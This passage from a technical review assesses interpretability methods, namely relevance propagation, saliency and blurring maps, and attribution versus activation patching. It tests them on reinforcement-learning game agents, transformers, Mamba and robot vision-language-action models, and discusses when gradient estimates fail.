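The CoinRun study examined one main agent in detail, whereas *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compared many agents throughout training. It covered four Atari games, a custom Pong game, and a simulated arm with 26 muscles. None of the networks had a recurrent layer. The game agents received the last four frames as input instead.

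Their method applies layer-wise relevance propagation twice. A first pass goes from the output to the last hidden layer, which in the game agents has 512 units, and selects the highest-scoring units that together hold 90% of the relevance. A second pass goes from each selected unit to the image. The score of an object o, such as the ball, is

$$
h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R^{(k)}_o(x),
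$$

where X is a set of 50 inputs, S is the set of selected units, R_k is unit k's relevance for the output, and R_o^(k) is the part of one unit of relevance, starting at k, that reaches the object's pixels. Suppose two hidden units have relevances of 3 and 1, and pass 80% and 10% of this to the ball. The ball's score is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.5.

A single pass from the output to the image would also give 2.5, because the rules divide relevance in proportions that don't depend on the amount. The two-pass method differs from a single pass only in leaving out the low-scoring units. The study therefore uses the hidden units to filter the pixel scores, and doesn't rank or test them.

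The rules also differ substantially from gradient-times-input. In the game agents, only positive contributions receive relevance, and the first layer distributes it in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the pixel values. The Lorenz study by Higgs and colleagues showed that changing the rule in even one layer can alter the scores considerably.

The clearest result comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. About 60% of the relevance fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a store of past experience, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn from recent experience. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the other agents played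 about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

The scores predicted which agents would fail, and the second recolouring is a useful control. In DQN agents, shrinking the replay buffer reduced both the relevance on the bricks and the drop in performance when they were recoloured. The effect was less clear in QR-DQN agents. Recolouring is still a broad intervention, since it tests whether an agent relies on the bricks' appearance but not whether it relies on any particular part of the network.

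The Pong experiment is less convincing as a test of attribution. Beylier and colleagues added a second ball and varied the rewards. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls, agents most often went for the ball with the higher relevance. But the rewards had trained the agents to prefer one ball, so any score that reflected the reward would have passed this test.

The arm experiment has a related problem. Agents that had to press buttons in shifting positions gave the buttons more relevance than agents with fixed buttons did (p = 0.009, ten agents in each group), but they had also learned the task much less well, averaging a score of −4.5 against 76.4. Incomplete learning could explain part of the difference in relevance. Plain gradients differed in the same direction, but not conclusively.

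### Gradient maps and blurred images

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main game results with plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and a method that blurs the image. All three methods, like the original one, showed the strong preference for bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents.

In 2018, gradients were the main tool for visualising such agents, and Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, considered the results generally poor. Their agents had an LSTM layer of 256 units between the image-processing layers and the output. They proposed blurring a small region of the current frame and measuring the change in the logits z:

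$$
S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2 ,
$$

where I is the original frame and I′ the blurred one. They argued that following a gradient can lead to images that never occur in the game, while a blur only makes the position of an object less certain. It costs more, though. With regions centred five pixels apart, an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 extra forward passes.

The evidence against gradients consisted of example pictures, without numbers, and the gradients weren't multiplied by the input. Multiplying would have made many of the maps look cleaner, but only because black pixels score zero, as in Kindermans and colleagues' digit images. We can therefore learn little about gradient-times-input from this comparison. In a two-ball Pong game, Beylier and colleagues later found that gradients and blurring both put more than 60% of the score on the background, and that relevance propagation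 put less there. Putting relevance on objects doesn't prove that a method is accurate either, but by this measure blurring had no clear advantage over gradients.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the blurring method on a case where they knew the answer. They put a row of pixels at the top of the screen that revealed which action an expert player would choose, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. Both kinds of agent played at least as well as humans and looked alike while playing, but the maps clearly highlighted the row only for the agents that could use it. This was a good test of the method on inputs, but they didn't report the same test for gradients.

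Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, viewed gradients more favourably, although they also found plain gradient maps too noisy for debugging. They compared maps for four agents, two of them with an LSTM, in Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave the best results. This reduces noise, but the result is no longer the derivative of the output, so multiplying it by the input would not give gradient-times-input.

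Their most useful evidence comes from programming errors. One of their networks had two streams, one estimating the value of the situation and the other the advantage of each action over the alternatives. It scored over 3,000 points, which seemed good, but the maps showed that only the advantage stream had learned anything sensible. This led the researchers to two errors in the value stream, a wrongly connected layer and a fault in how the streams merged. In another network, the gradient from the output was zero, so they checked the layers one by one and found that learning had stopped at the recurrent layers.

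These cases support using gradients to find broken parts of a network, where the signal is missing or chaotic, but they are much weaker support for using gradients to rank the units of a working controller. Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye and didn't ablate the highlighted features to see whether the agents needed them.

### Policies that could ignore the screen

Even an accurate map can lead to the wrong conclusion about an agent's strategy. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) showed this with recurrent policies for seven Atari games and three simple control tasks. The study converted each policy into a finite-state machine by replacing the network's continuous memory and observations with discrete codes. Most states had only one possible next state, and the next state depended on the observation only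 at decision points.

The researchers adapted integrated gradients to find which pixels mattered at a decision point, by comparing two observations that led to different branches. In the Atari games, the highlighted pixels often made little strategic sense, so the researchers removed all but one branch at decision points and measured the score again. The table shows the results for the coarser of two discrete versions of each policy.

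| Task | Decision points, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 and 0 | 404 and 404 |
| Seaquest | 46 and 0 | 2,580 and 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 and 0 | 1,820 and 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 and 2 | 500 and 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 and 184 | 180.4 and 172.2 |

All seven Atari policies kept their scores with no decision points. They had become fixed sequences of actions that did not depend on the screen. The original Space Invaders policy did respond to the screen at 102 decision points, but none of those responses improved its score.

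This changes how we should read earlier maps. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from theirs that a Space Invaders agent had learned to aim at individual aliens. That was a different agent and it may really have aimed, but we can't tell from a map alone whether it was aiming or following a memorised sequence in which some pixels happened to affect the next action. They did suspect something similar in Pong, where the map showed almost no response to the approaching ball, which they explained by the game's predictability. Memory could also explain it, because they blurred only the current frame and the LSTM could still supply the ball's earlier positions.

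The gradient correctly identifies the pixels that affect the machine's choice of branch. The mistake is to assume that the choice affects the score. The same mistake is possible with a walking robot, where a unit can affect a torque but feedback through the body cancels the effect.

The result depends heavily on the games being deterministic, which lets one sequence of actions succeed every time. A robot that is pushed at random moments can't rely on such a sequence, and Lunar Lander, a control task, kept most of its decision points. Danesh and colleagues also list more random environments as a limitation of their approach. An engineer could still run a version of their test on a robot by repeating an earlier push exactly and replaying the torques recorded during that recovery. If the robot still recovers, the attribution scores for that recovery don't show which sensor signals it needed.

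### Recurrent units

None of these studies uses gradient-times-input as its main method, but one small experiment by Greydanus and colleagues comes very close to it. To see when memory mattered, they reduced the LSTM's whole cell state by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. If s_j(z_a) is the gradient-times-input score of cell j for the logit of action a, the change in that logit is approximately

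$$
\Delta z_a \approx -0.01 \sum_j s_j(z_a).
$$

The experiment therefore measures the sum of the cells' scores, much as Mozer and Smolensky's coefficient measures the score of a single unit.

In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders there was no clear pattern. Greydanus and colleagues call the results preliminary and point out that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, not just to a change in memory. A control that reduced the image signal by 1% at the same moments would help distinguish these explanations.

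The sum also has the weaknesses of the individual cell scores. Two cells with scores of 3 and −3 for every logit cancel, although removing either could change the action. A saturated cell adds almost nothing to the sum, even if the policy depends on it completely. So a small effect is weak evidence that the agent isn't using its memory. Even when the effect is large, it doesn't identify the cells responsible.

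Only three of these studies examined agents with recurrent layers. Greydanus and colleagues slightly changed the whole cell state, Danesh and colleagues removed transitions from a discrete copy of the policy, and Rosynski and colleagues compared maps without intervening on the memory. None of them ablated individual recurrent units that an attribution method had ranked highly. Of the experiments described so far, only those on the quadruped did this in a trained recurrent controller.

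## Checks against direct interventions in transformers and robot models

Researchers who study language models routinely overwrite a single activation, measure how the output changes, and compare the result with an estimate from gradients. The estimate uses almost the same formula as gradient-times-input, so these comparisons test the method on a far larger scale than the quadruped study did.

### Activation patching and its estimate

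Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with its value from another run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the altered prompt again with one activation copied from the original. If the model's prediction shifts back to "Mary", that activation is enough to carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

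Copying an activation in the other direction, from the altered prompt into the original, tests how much the right answer depends on that activation. This resembles ablation, but the replacement is a value the network actually produces. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for patching.

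Let M be the output to explain, h_j an activation and h′_j its replacement. Attribution patching estimates the effect of the patch from the gradient:

$$
M(h_j \leftarrow h'_j) - M \;\approx\; (h'_j - h_j)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}.
$$

When the replacement value is zero, the right-hand side is −h_j · ∂M/∂h_j, the gradient-times-input score with its sign reversed. The sign changes because the score measures the unit's contribution, while the patch measures the effect of removing it. When the replacement is the unit's average, the estimate is the negative of the score computed with that average subtracted from h_j.

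The same approximation is used for patching a unit and for setting it to zero, but setting it to zero may change its activation much more. Two prompts that differ by one word often produce similar activations, and Nanda's argument for attribution patching is that a patch should be a small, local change. Good results for attribution patching are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the approximation works for removing a unit altogether.

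Researchers estimate the effects of patching to save computation. Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation, whereas attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a language model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 words or word pieces.

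### Early checks on language models

A transformer keeps a running vector for each word, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads bring in information from other words, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process each word's vector separately. Nanda reports that attribution patching works decently for the outputs of attention heads but badly for the residual stream. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses and to choose which activations to test with actual patching.

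Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between components instead of the components. They kept the highest-scoring connections and compared them with circuits, the sets of connected components that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for a behaviour. In two of three tasks, their method beat a slower one based on real patching.

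Yet its scores agreed only weakly with the measured effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, R² was 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. Syed and colleagues infer from the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be, but the slope alone doesn't show this. It equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so here it means that the estimates and the measured effects had almost the same spread. The outliers they examined are better evidence. There, the effect levelled off as they moved the activation towards its replacement, so the gradient at the start exaggerated the full effect.

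The gradient-based estimate fails completely if the output being explained has zero gradient. This happens if a researcher chooses to explain how far the output has moved from its original value, because that distance is at its minimum before anything changes. For a robot, explaining the squared change in torque, (a − a₀)², would give every unit a score of zero. Explaining the torque itself avoids this problem.

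Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives to locate the activations with the largest measured effects. They report ranks and pass counts rather than correlations, so the study supports using the method to build a shortlist but gives little information about the size of its errors.

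Most of its failures to detect important activations had one of two causes. The first is saturation. Attention heads compare a vector called a query with others called keys, and turn the results into weights between 0 and 1. When only one key changes, its weight follows a sigmoid curve. If the sigmoid's input falls from 5 to −1, the weight drops from 0.993 to 0.269, a change of −0.72, but the gradient at 5 predicts a change of −0.04. The same error would occur with an LSTM gate. Kramár and colleagues fix the error in attention by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

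The other cause is cancellation between routes. If an activation adds 5 to the output directly and subtracts 4 through a later layer, its real effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the later route by 25%, the estimated effect is zero. Two of the worst-missed neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects. To catch such cases, the improved method, AtP\*, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute scores.

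Kramár and colleagues also describe patching random subsets of the activations outside the shortlist to check for any it missed. Rush and colleagues' random sampling of recurrent units served the same purpose and found the five memory cells that their scores had missed. A longer shortlist would be another safeguard. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used an attribution method to reduce about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small to 3,000 before searching with real patches, and the resulting circuits included important connections that the method had ranked too low.

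### Replacing gradients with relevance coefficients

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) kept the difference between activations but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. They compared attribution patching (AtP) and their own relevance patching (RelP) with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's. The table gives the correlations, rounded to two decimal places.

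| Model | Residual stream: AtP, RelP | Attention outputs: AtP, RelP | MLP outputs: AtP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
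| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

Plain gradients work well for attention outputs in six of the eight models. They are much less reliable for the residual stream and for MLP outputs, where RelP is better in every model. Nanda attributes the failure in the residual stream to the stream's large activations and to layer normalisation, which rescales them before they enter each block.

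The problem appears in a simplified version that divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its first entry becomes 0.6. Patching in the vector (5, 0) raises that entry to 1, an increase of 0.4. The gradient estimate is 0.64 because it extrapolates from the initial rate at which the length changes. Treating the length as a constant, as RelP does, gives 0.4 here because both vectors have the same length.

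Gradient-times-input does even worse in this example. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its normalised form, so normalisation is a function of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the scores of the vector's entries add up to zero. For (3, 4), the first entry of the normalised vector is 0.6, but the scores for that output are 0.384 and −0.384.

The first MLP block has a different problem. In GPT-2 small it works as an extension of the model's word list, so patching its output is a large change, like exchanging one word for another. The later layers may respond to the two words quite differently.

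These results are limited evidence about single units. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the numbers in each vector, so errors for individual units could cancel. The prompts all came from three templates. The correlations also ignore scale, so estimates that were all exactly ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, even RelP's correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.62.

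### Detecting a bad estimate

A researcher can also use the curvature of the output to check a gradient estimate before running any patches. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for a change δ in the activations as

$$
\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms},
$$

where H is the table of second derivatives of the output. They divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate. If the ratio is near zero, the estimate is probably good, and if it is near 1 or higher, the error may be as large as the estimate itself. Adding the curvature term corrects part of the error, and splitting the change into several steps corrects more. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in an 8-billion-parameter model.

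*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) supports a simpler fix, taking the gradient midway between the two activations. At the position where the model reads out its answer, the resulting estimate came close to the total effect of patching.

The saturated LSTM cell from earlier, with an output gate of 0.9 and a cell state of 3, shows how well each repair can work when the cell state goes to zero.

| Method | Estimated fall in the hidden state |
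|---|---|
| Gradient at 3 | 0.027 |
| Gradient at 3 plus curvature | 0.106 |
| Gradient at the midpoint, 1.5 | 0.488 |
| Gradient plus curvature, in five steps | 0.879 |
| Actual fall | 0.896 |

Zhang and Wang's ratio is about 3 for this cell, which correctly indicates that the plain estimate is unreliable. But a single correction is far from enough, because the curve is almost flat at 3 and bends mostly further along.

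In transformers, the error depended mainly on how the later layers responded. It was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function (0.04), and corrections based on that curvature alone made the estimates worse. In a walking controller, over a single time step, the cell's own tanh is the only nonlinearity between an old cell state and the torque, so its curvature accounts for the whole error.

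### Robot models that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are controllers that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, a model trained on images and text processes the scene and the instruction. A second network, called the action expert, uses the result to refine random noise step by step into a short sequence of actions.

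Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and altered the instructions. They substituted synonyms, more general words or objects not in the scene, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", or deleted the instruction. They then used attribution patching to estimate how the attention output of each layer in the action expert affected the squared error between the expert's prediction and a target from the demonstration. They checked some of the layers with activation patching. This locates layers that respond to language, a first step in circuit discovery, but it doesn't identify a circuit of connected units.

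GR00T and π0.5 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but much less to general words or absent objects. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers and followed a periodic pattern that matches where the action expert takes in language. In π0.5, they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

Direct interventions confirmed the estimates for only one of the models.

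| Model | Pearson correlation with activation patching | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

None of the correlations for π0.5 is statistically significant. With reversed directions, the gradient estimates in four of its layers were close to zero or slightly positive, at most 0.0013, while the effects measured by activation patching were about −0.05 to −0.35. By the study's formula, a negative effect means that restoring the activation from the correct instruction reduces the error, as expected. The gradient estimates therefore failed to show a large effect and had the wrong sign. The paper suggests that negative effects in late layers may come from the network repairing itself, but this is doubtful because negative effects are the ordinary result under the formula. The correlations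 don't depend on how the sign is interpreted, provided that both methods use the same sign convention.

Activation patching thus supports the claim that reversed directions matter in π0.5. But the π0.5 findings that rest on attribution patching alone, such as the model's slightly greater sensitivity to verbs than to nouns, have little support. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the estimates for π0.5 are inaccurate because nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because GR00T's action module has 32 layers and its estimates were accurate. The study didn't isolate which of the several differences between the models matters.

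The test measures how language affects a model's predictions, not whether the robot acts correctly. It compared each prediction with a demonstration of the original instruction, so a model that correctly obeyed a reversed direction would also show a higher error. The robots never carried out the altered actions, so the test doesn't capture how the body and controller affect each other in a closed loop.

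### From transformers to a recurrent controller

A walking controller's small size makes it easier to check by direct intervention. In Rush and colleagues' network, only the LSTM layer and the output layer lie between an old cell state and the current torques. If we recompute the LSTM step exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do with attention weights, only the linear output layer remains, and it needs no approximation. Testing every cell at one moment takes 128 short calculations. The main argument for attribution patching, that real patching takes too much computation, therefore doesn't apply to the current-step effects of single cells.

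Measuring effects on the whole recovery is also feasible. Patching each of the 128 cells at each of the 22 control steps in the first stride after a push would take 2,816 simulated pushes, which would fit into a single batch of the size Rush and colleagues used in training. Each simulation could start from the same state, and the researcher could measure the change in hip angle instead of counting falls. The experiment would include the later steps and the body's response, but like single ablations, it would miss cells that can replace one another.

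Choosing the replacement value for an activation is harder in a robot model than in a text model. Two prompts can match word for word except for one name, so each activation in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. After a robot is pushed, its strides no longer line up with those of an undisturbed robot, so its activations have no obvious counterparts.

The transformer results provide little evidence about the accuracy of scores unrolled over many steps. Attention can read an earlier word's vector directly, so the number of layers limits the length of any path between two words, however far apart they are. In an LSTM, a signal from 50 steps ago has to pass through 50 updates, each with its own gates. An estimate that is accurate across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small may not be accurate across those 50 updates. The robot models do not test this either, because Wulff and Cangelosi gave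 them only the current images, joint readings and instruction, with no memory from earlier control steps.

State-space models are a closer comparison because they carry a recurrent state from word to word. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) ranked the connections in such a model by attribution patching and searched for the smallest set that kept the model's performance above a target. This tests the set as a whole, so some individual scores could be wrong without affecting the result. One version of the method averages the gradient over several partly patched runs, as integrated gradients does. This is a sensible precaution because plain gradient-times-input ranked Mamba's inputs no better than chance in the MambaLRP tests.
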